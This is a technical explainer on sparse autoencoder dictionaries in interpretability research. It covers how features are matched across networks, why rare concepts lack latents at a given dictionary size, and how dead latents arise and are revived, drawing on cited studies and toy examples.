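# Dictionary capacity, rare features and reconstruction error: when a missing feature match does not mean a missing feature

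## What has to go right before a feature is matched across two networks?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces one such list, an activation vector, per token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". To check whether findings about one network hold for another, they list the features of both and look for matches.

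The universality hypothesis holds that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as an openly speculative claim. They called their evidence anecdotal, since it consisted of a few low-level visual features, such as curve detectors, that they had seen in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and other image networks. If the strong form is true, researchers could perhaps build a periodic table of features that holds for every network, but if it is mostly false, they have to study a handful of important networks one by one. The evidence has since grown, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found similar representations across random starting weights, widths, architectures and even training tasks. However, some features recur nearly everywhere and others hardly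 at all. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored individual dimensions of 162 trained vision networks for how widely they recur, and found an average of 0.196, against 0.030 for random noise, with a wide spread. A researcher who finds no counterpart for a feature therefore has to work out whether the other network lacks it or the matching method missed it.

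### Features as directions

Most of this work treats a feature as a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and networks appear to hold many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies the likely explanation, superposition, in which a network gives its features directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two of them are then seldom active at once.

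Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparser, the networks represented more of them. So a network can lack a feature, but it can also store one in a direction that is not orthogonal to those of many other features.

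Three features in two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

A token with only feature 1, at strength 2, produces the activation $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative numbers to zero, an operation known as ReLU, leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the true strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the same readout gives ½, ½ and 0, half the true strengths, a shortfall called interference.

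### Learning the dictionary

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler model that researchers train to find them. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into $F$ numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic:

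$$a_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\, \mathbf{w}_i$$

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over tokens of}\;\left( \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} a_i\, \|\mathbf{w}_i\| \right)$$

Each index $i$ refers to one latent, an entry in the dictionary, and $a_i$ is its activation. Its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ determines when it activates, and its decoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The biases $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are learned offsets. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder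 vectors to compensate. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ latents with the largest activations on each token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses TopK.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that activations are sparse sums of unknown true features, and they want the dictionary to contain a close copy of every one. The loss measures only squared error and activity, and a dictionary can do well on both while missing a feature.

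Four quantities describe a trained SAE:

- Dictionary size is the total number of latents, $F$. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had 33,554,432.
- L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, fewer than 300 in each of their SAEs.
- A dead latent is one that never activates on a stated sample of tokens (ten million in their case). The others are alive. Dead latents still count towards dictionary size.
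- Unexplained variance is the share of activation variance left in the reconstruction error, $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 / \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. Some authors call it dark matter. Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

None of these is a count of missing features, as the toy network shows. Suppose every token carries exactly one feature at strength 2: feature 1 on 49.5% of tokens, feature 2 on another 49.5%, and feature 3 on the remaining 1%. The biases stay at zero, and the dictionary has two latents, along $d_1$ and $d_2$. On a token with feature 3, the activation is $(-1, -\sqrt{3})$, which has a negative dot product with both directions, so both latents stay at zero and the entire activation becomes reconstruction error. L0 is 0.99, no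 latent is dead, and the unexplained variance is about 1.3%. These are very good results, even though the dictionary lacks one of the network's three features. Feature 3 is an unlearned feature, meaning one that the network represents but no latent stands for.

### Pairing the latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the order of an SAE's latents doesn't affect the function it computes. Latent 17 in one dictionary therefore has no particular relationship to latent 17 in another, so matching latents across dictionaries requires a pairing rule. Two rules are in common use.

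For two dictionaries trained on the same activations, the usual rule is the cosine similarity of decoder vectors,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Paulo and Belrose apply a strict version. They pair latents one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. The rest they call orphans. Lim and colleagues keep the 0.7 but use decoder vectors alone, and let several latents claim the same partner. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbour hardly changed which latents counted as shared. The dictionaries need not be the same size, either: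 *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* used the rule on networks that process molecules, and this 2025 paper found that at an early layer over 80% of latents had a partner above 0.9 in a dictionary twice as large.

In at least one small language model, Pythia-70m, similar direction is a good sign of similar behaviour. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of feature pairs matched by cosine, using the same text for both features. The median correlation was 0.90 for these pairs and 0.03 or less for the second-best matches by cosine.

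The cosine rule fails between two networks because the coordinates of their activation spaces are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors at a language model's input. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, the network computes exactly what it did before, but its features point in different directions. In the toy example, if $M$ is a quarter turn, feature 1 moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so its cosine with its earlier direction is 0. The turned feature 3 now has a cosine of 0.87 with the old feature 1, well over the threshold, so the rule pairs the wrong two features. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such false matches are rare, and the rule finds no matches instead. When Lim and colleagues turned one of their dictionaries by a random rotation, which preserves every angle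 inside it, no pair of original and rotated features reached a cosine of 0.7.

The cosine between features from two networks is often undefined because the networks' activation vectors have different numbers of entries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 entries, with Pythia-160m, whose vectors have 768.

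The way round this is to ignore directions and compare when latents activate. Run the same text through both networks, record each latent's activation on every token, and for latent $i$ of network A find the latent of network B with the highest Pearson correlation:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^A_i - \mu^A_i)(v^B_j - \mu^B_j)\right]}{\sigma^A_i\, \sigma^B_j}$$

Here $v$ is a latent's activation on a token, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, computed this over a million tokens to compare Pythia-160M, a standard transformer, with Mamba, which passes information along the text through a recurrent state. Lan and colleagues compare only networks that split text into the same tokens, because the correlation needs a common list of positions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*,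 give the clearest case. They trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights, and trained an SAE on each. A latent for Arabic script in one SAE had a counterpart in the other, with a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens.

Either rule yields a number, and someone still has to choose the threshold for a match. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compares a Mamba model with Pythia-70m by Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. It sets the threshold for alignment at 0.35 and reports that 99.98% of Mamba's latents cleared it. But the highest overlap was 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would have produced no matches. The researchers chose their thresholds from the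 observed scores and left a chance baseline to future work. The comparison badly needs that baseline, because two unrelated latents that each fired on a random 55% of tokens would score 0.38, above the threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence for universality, and finding no matches at a higher threshold would have been equally weak evidence against it.

### Four conditions

Suppose network A represents some feature. A comparison of dictionaries will correctly report a counterpart in network B only if all of the following hold:

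1. A's dictionary learned the feature, so that one of its latents stands for it.
2. B represents the feature.
3. B's dictionary learned it.
4. The matching rule recognises the two latents as a pair.

A missing match therefore means that at least one of these four conditions failed. Only one of them, that B represents the feature, concerns a difference between the two networks. The more often the other three fail, the weaker a missing match is as evidence that B lacks the feature.

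If A's dictionary never learned the feature, there is no latent to look up, and the comparison omits the feature without any indication. A's dictionary can also contain latents that don't represent any feature of A. An SAE is trained only on activations, so in principle it can pick up structure in the text that doesn't affect what the network does. Bricken and colleagues checked for this with their Arabic latent by subtracting its contribution from the activations, which made the network's predictions on Arabic text worse. Few comparisons run that check on every latent. Wang and colleagues found that the latents with the lowest correlations were mostly uninterpretable, and they suspect that noise from training is the cause. A latent produced by such noise has no counterpart because it doesn't represent a feature.

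B's dictionary can miss a feature for want of room, as the two-latent dictionary did. It can also cover the same ground with different latents, and then it is the matching rule that fails. Bricken and colleagues saw this in dictionaries of different sizes for a single network. With 512 latents, one of them fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three, mainly for letters, for digits, and for strings that decode to ordinary text. This is feature splitting, the replacement of one latent by several narrower ones. If each narrow latent fired on a third of the broad one's tokens at equal strength, its correlation with the broad latent would be about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7 the broad latent would be an orphan, although the larger dictionary covers base64 completely. (A crosscoder, one dictionary trained jointly on both networks, does away with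 the pairing step but still has a limited number of latents.)

The correlation rule also rejects some kinds of features more often than others. Wang and colleagues inspected their pairs and found that those with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when they shared a theme, because the two latents fired most strongly on different examples of it. A fixed threshold will therefore tend to discard abstract features first, and these are often the features a comparison is meant to find. The rule can also match features that are different. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, which would be highly correlated.

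Bricken and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they compared two transformers. The median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other. For latents with much weaker matches, they could say only that the dictionaries might have split features differently or that the two networks might have learned different features.

In the toy example, the match scores are the same whether a network lacks feature 3 or only its dictionary lacks a latent for it. Network A has all three features and a dictionary with all three latents. Network B also has all three features, but only the two-latent dictionary from before. Network C has the same two-latent dictionary but lacks feature 3, so its activation is zero on the 1% of tokens where A and B have that feature. The latents of B and C fire on the same tokens at the same strengths, so their correlations with A's latents are identical.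 Features 1 and 2 match perfectly, and A's third latent gets a best score of about −0.1 in either case. B and C differ in their reconstruction error, which the matching rule does not use. On the tokens with feature 3, the error has length 2 in B and zero in C.

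## How rare can a concept be and still get its own place in a dictionary?

The two-latent dictionary in the toy example had no latent for feature 3, the rarest of the three. Leaving out that feature added the least squared error, 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 per token, whereas leaving out feature 1 would have added 0.495 × 4 = 1.98. If real dictionaries are like this, a concept's frequency helps predict whether it has a latent. Templeton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on their three dictionaries for the same middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

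### The completeness study

They started from a list of concepts and looked for matching latents. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the largest activations on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any of the explanations identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

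The best-known result concerns London's boroughs. Sonnet could list all of them when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60%. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had extracted. That is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because the model could store the fact that Havering is a borough without giving it a separate direction in the middle layer. The test can also miss a latent that exists, for example one that ranks sixth on the last token or one that Sonnet explains badly. The missing 40% are probably features the dictionary didn't learn, but nobody has confirmed this for each borough.

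The researchers then asked what decides whether a concept has a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing single-word names with few other meanings. They counted how often each name occurs in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that occur often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that occur rarely or never did not. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was roughly the same in all four categories.

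A simple rule fits the results. The frequency at which a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a latent is slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

$$f_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

The dead latents make a large difference here:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents | Threshold by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
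| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but reaches concepts only about 11 times rarer. A concept at the threshold of one occurrence per twelve million tokens, or roughly nine million English words, turns up about once in ninety long novels. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. The shared curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so within a band of frequencies some concepts have a latent and others that are equally common don't.

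For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the rule requires about a billion alive latents, some 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If a feature must appear a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. The computing required grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so training 85 times the latents on 85 times the data would take about 7,000 times as much computing for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues expected that extracting every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing than training Sonnet did.

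### Why rare concepts lose out

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. An SAE has $N$ latents to share out. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N,$$

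where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on a token with that feature. The simplest case has discrete features, each either present at strength 1 or absent. (The paper's main concern is features that spread over several dimensions, which can take up many latents each.) Without a latent, a discrete feature costs 1 in squared error whenever it appears. With one latent the error disappears and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. A second latent would add nothing.

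The first latent for feature $i$ therefore saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$ per token. Since $1-\lambda$ is the same for every feature, the best solution gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features and none to the rest. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens saves 9 × 10⁻⁷ per token. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens saves a twelfth as much, so if there is room for only one of the two, the best solution leaves out the rarer concept.

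Real features also differ in strength. If a feature appears at strength $a$, leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the reconstruction error, and giving it a latent lowers the average loss by $p_i(a^2-\lambda)$. A latent for a feature of twice the strength therefore lowers the loss about four times as much, so the feature can be about four times rarer and still get a latent. If all features were equally strong, the cutoff would be sharp, so differences in strength may be one reason the measured curve is gradual. Two networks can also represent the same concept, one strongly and one faintly, and only the first network's dictionary will have a latent for it.

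*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) confirms on synthetic data that squared error gives rare features too little weight and that SAEs reconstruct them poorly. It proposes measuring the reconstruction error for each feature separately and then averaging over features, so that a rare feature counts as much as a common one. In the toy example, the two-latent dictionary would have an error of 0 for features 1 and 2 and an error of 1 for feature 3, so the average would be 33%, compared with 1.3% under the ordinary measure. The calculation needs the true features, which nobody has for a real network.

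The allocation argument gives the order in which features get latents. To find the frequency of the rarest feature that gets one, we also need to know how quickly frequencies fall off down the list. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain their rule. Under Zipf's law, the $n$th most common item is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If $N$ latents cover the $N$ most common features, the last of them has frequency $p_1/N$, where $p_1$ is the frequency of the most common feature. This is slightly below $1/N$ if the most common feature is present on nearly every token.

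The threshold depends on how concept frequencies are distributed. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-s}$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents reaches concepts $10^s$ times rarer, which is 10 times for Zipf's law ($s=1$) and 32 times for $s=1.5$. To estimate the exponent, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. They measured slopes of −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. If latents corresponded one to one with features, a tenfold increase in size would then reach concepts only four to five and a half times rarer. But they warn that the correspondence is imperfect. The slopes also come from latents ranked between 100th and 10,000th, which fire far more often than once in a million tokens, so the exponent for rare features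 is still unknown.

The argument also assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie at right angles, and Michaud and colleagues concede that real networks violate both assumptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a weaker result that does without them. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed features and that no two features always occur together. They also assume that the SAE comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, with a suitable number of latents active at a time. A dictionary of size $m$ then recovers every feature whose frequency satisfies

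$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side is, up to that constant, the combined frequency of everything beyond the $m$ most common features.

This supports the claim that common features come first, but its condition is much stricter than $1/N$. For frequencies that fall as $i^{-2}$, it guarantees on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ features, or about a thousand for a dictionary of a million. Under Zipf's law it guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of features, because the rare features together outweigh any single one. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction than the theorem guarantees, and they think the bound is loose. The $1/N$ rule currently rests more on Templeton and colleagues' measurements than on any proof.

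### Olah's dark matter

Two months after the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Chris Olah, one of its authors, considered how many features might lie below the threshold. His note appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection that readers are asked to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The largest dictionary, which he credits with 13 million features, has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Yet Claude also has information about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about street intersections. Olah reckons that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests at least a hundred times more features, or over a billion in total, each correspondingly rarer. By the threshold rule, the rarest would need a dictionary with about that many latents.

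Olah makes a similar argument about people. Claude has information about him, although the dictionary is far from having a latent for him. Networks may also have features that serve only to recall memorised passages, and these could be numerous and extremely rare. Olah calls such features the dark matter of interpretability. He compares dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed only the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones, but may never reach much of the universe.

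A very large number of rare features may account for little variance, so dark matter in this sense is different from unexplained variance. A billion features that each occur once in a billion tokens would average one per token, compared with an L0 of up to 300 in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. Olah says that rare features may be the vast majority of features and still matter less.

The San Francisco estimate and the borough result both infer how many features a model has from what it has learned. But a model might identify a particular coffee shop by combining broader features for a café, a neighbourhood and the words in the name, instead of having a feature for that shop. The hundredfold figure is best read as an illustration of how large the shortfall could be.

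Olah thinks it possible, but very uncertain, that some variant of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient. The answer determines whether the rarest features are out of reach permanently or only for now. Templeton and colleagues mention two directions. One is to reduce the compute each latent needs, perhaps by splitting the dictionary into specialised parts and running only a few at a time. The other is to learn rare features from fewer examples, perhaps using gradients, which measure how the network's output depends on its activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes SAEs that specialise in rare concepts. That could be enough for comparing networks if the researcher already knows which subject matters.

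### How far to trust the threshold

The frequencies in the completeness study come from searching text for each name with a space on either side. Templeton and colleagues note that a search for "lead" also finds the verb. The search must also miss some names, such as those followed by a comma or written in another script, even though many of Sonnet's latents respond to the same concept across languages. If the counts are off by a factor of two, so is the threshold. The change in the threshold with dictionary size is more reliable, because all three dictionaries were measured against the same counts, so most of the error cancels.

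A more serious difficulty is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled the text Anthropic used to train Sonnet, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was also rare for the model. If a concept has no latent, the SAE may have seen it too seldom, or Sonnet itself may have learned it poorly. Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell which frequency matters. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone comparing two networks, because in the first case the network has the feature and in the second it may not.

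Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that an SAE's training data affects which features it learns. They used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Keeping each model fixed, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another at a cosine of 0.7, and latents that were common in both collections were more likely to have one. Different seeds would presumably cause some of the mismatch even on identical data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of frequency.

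Combinations of latents complicate the rule further, because a concept without its own latent can still be present in the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be specified by two latents together, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state. If the other network's dictionary has a latent for New York City alone, that latent will have no match in this dictionary, as with the split base64 latent. Its correlation with a latent that fires on a hundred times as many tokens, at equal strength, would be only about 0.1.

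Combinations of features can also take up latents that the allocation argument would assign to rare features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger SAEs may learn narrower, composite concepts because these improve sparsity, as well as concepts that smaller SAEs lack. Michaud and colleagues' set-up can be used to show how this could happen. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda = 0.1$ for each active latent, and two features that already have latents occur together on 1 token in 100,000. With a third latent for the pair, one latent would be active on those tokens instead of two, which lowers the average loss per token by 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶. A latent for a new feature lowers it by 0.9 times the feature's frequency. The latent for the pair therefore lowers the loss more than a latent for any unlearned feature rarer than about 1 token in 900,000.

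*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports a test on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The test used eight benchmark datasets to check whether a single latent is enough to detect a known property. Accuracy did not rise consistently with dictionary size, and the pattern differed across datasets. A larger dictionary will usually include latents for rarer concepts, but it may not have one for a particular concept.

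### Other models and public dictionaries

Peng and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries learn common features first, using sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a matching latent in every larger one, and more common features were more likely to persist. They then used labelled examples of geographical categories, species and word prefixes to find the latent that best picked out each category. Average scores were highest in the two largest dictionaries for both broad and narrow categories. These results broadly agree with those from Claude 3 Sonnet, but they don't test the $1/N$ threshold. Peng and colleagues also measured frequency as the share of passages with a feature, which isn't comparable with a rate per token.

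Tests of this kind favor larger dictionaries, which offer more latents to choose from. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured this bias on vision models by scoring untrained SAEs. Their scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. After the researchers subtracted this baseline, one type of SAE did best at 512 latents and got worse beyond that. The completeness study is less affected because it considered five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size. The vision study also gives an example of a rare concept that got no latent, purple underparts in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for it showed the attribute, and the researchers attribute this to the small number of such birds in the data.

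The large public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models have far fewer latents than Anthropic's largest. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's download page for one of these models, lists dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents and generally recommends the middle two. The largest is no larger than one for the older Gemma 2 2B, which Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists at 1,048,576 latents.

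If the rule carries over to Gemma and every latent is alive, the recommended sizes have thresholds of about 1 in 65,000 and 1 in 260,000 tokens. These figures are extrapolated from one layer of one model, but even a threshold several times lower would exclude most of the information a language model stores about individual places and people. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably be missing from both networks' dictionaries, so comparing them would not reveal it.

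Concepts near the threshold produce misleading orphans. Suppose two networks represent such concepts equally well, their dictionaries are the same size, and each concept has a 50% chance of getting a latent in each dictionary. If the two chances are independent, half of the concepts with a latent in the first dictionary will have none in the second. The effect is larger when the dictionaries differ in size. A dictionary of a million latents compared with one of 64,000 should produce orphans for most concepts that occur between once in 65,000 and once in a million tokens, even if the networks are identical. An orphan latent's firing rate is easy to measure. If it is near or below one over the number of alive latents in the other dictionary, the missing match is very weak evidence that the other network lacks the concept.

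## How much of a dictionary's size is available for rare features?

How common a concept must be to get its own latent depends on the number of alive latents, which can be far below the dictionary size. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest and 65%, or about 22 million, in the largest. Some alive latents are near-copies of one another, and others divide up something that a smaller dictionary already covered, so there are fewer distinct features than alive latents.

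### How a latent dies

Training adjusts each latent using its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the latent's vectors and bias changed slightly. If a latent's pre-activation is well below zero on every token, the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a slight change to its vectors or bias doesn't alter that. Its gradient is therefore zero, so training leaves it unchanged.

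The toy network shows that a latent can point in the right direction and still never activate. Suppose the two-latent dictionary gains a third latent exactly along $d_3$, but with a bias of −3. On tokens with feature 3 at strength 2, the latent's value before the ReLU is 2 − 3 = −1. On all other tokens it is −1 − 3 = −4. The latent never activates, so the dictionary has three latents but still covers only two features.

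In a TopK dictionary, a latent can also be dead because its value never ranks among the $k$ largest on any token, even if that value is positive on many tokens.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that in some networks, most latents either never fire or fire on every token before training begins. The cause is activation entries that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 on every token while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of −0.01 on that entry gets −10 from it every time, so it stays below zero on any text and never fires. If the weight is +0.01 instead, the latent fires on every token.

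More generally, a latent's response splits into a constant part and a part that varies with the text:

$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation. Let $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\| / \|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. If the encoder vectors start in random directions, the constant parts spread out $\gamma$ times as widely as the varying parts. A latent is dead when its constant part is so negative that even the largest varying part in a sample of $N$ tokens can't make up for it. The probability of this is

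$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens $C$ is about 4.26. With $\gamma = 1$, hardly any latents start dead. With $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules, 39% do. The TopK ranking makes things much worse, and the corresponding formula gives 98% for a dictionary of 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time.

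Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the initial share of dead latents well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU route and 0.89 for TopK. With identical training settings, the dictionary for GPT-2, which has a $\gamma$ below 1, ended with almost no dead latents, while 72% of the latents in AlphaFold3's dictionary were dead.

### Bringing latents back

The oldest remedy for dead latents is resampling, in which the researcher periodically gives them new weights during training that point towards activations with a large reconstruction error. In the toy dictionary, all of the error is on tokens with feature 3, so a resampled third latent with a new bias would match the missing feature.

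Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two others, which they developed at OpenAI. One is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It takes the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that the main dictionary leaves and rebuilds it as $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ from dead latents alone, typically the 512 with the largest values on that token. The total loss becomes

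$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\, \|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Dead latents then get a gradient that pulls them towards whatever the dictionary is missing, for about 10% more computing. The other remedy is to start each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, so that it initially adds the same direction that it detects.

In tests on GPT-2, up to 90% of latents died without either remedy. Gao and colleagues used both to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. About 15 million were alive, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, even though Anthropic's is twice the size. The two teams used the same definition of dead but trained their dictionaries on different networks.

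In the version of AuxK that Simon and colleagues tested, the auxiliary loss also applies a ReLU, so a latent with a negative value on every token still gets no gradient. The toy latent with a bias of −3 would stay dead. AuxK can revive only latents that are positive but never rank high enough. The others recover only when a shared offset changes. Many SAEs subtract this offset from the activation before encoding it, and once it matches the mean activation, the constant part disappears. At high $\gamma$ this takes too long. In synthetic tests with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps.

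Mean-centring fixes this by setting the offset to the centre of the activations from the start. On AlphaFold3, it cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%. It failed on only one network in the study, the genomic model Evo1, where 58% of latents were still dead after training. Nearly all of the variance in Evo1's activations lies in four directions out of 4,096, so latents that point in other directions never rank among the $k$ largest. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction fixed this too.

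Recent results with and without remedies look like this:

| Network and dictionary | Remedy | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, about 2 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | None | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | AuxK and parallel start | 7% |
| ESM3, a protein model, middle layer (Simon and colleagues) | None | About 75% |
| Same layer | AuxK | About 25% |
| Same layer | Mean-centring | Near 0% |

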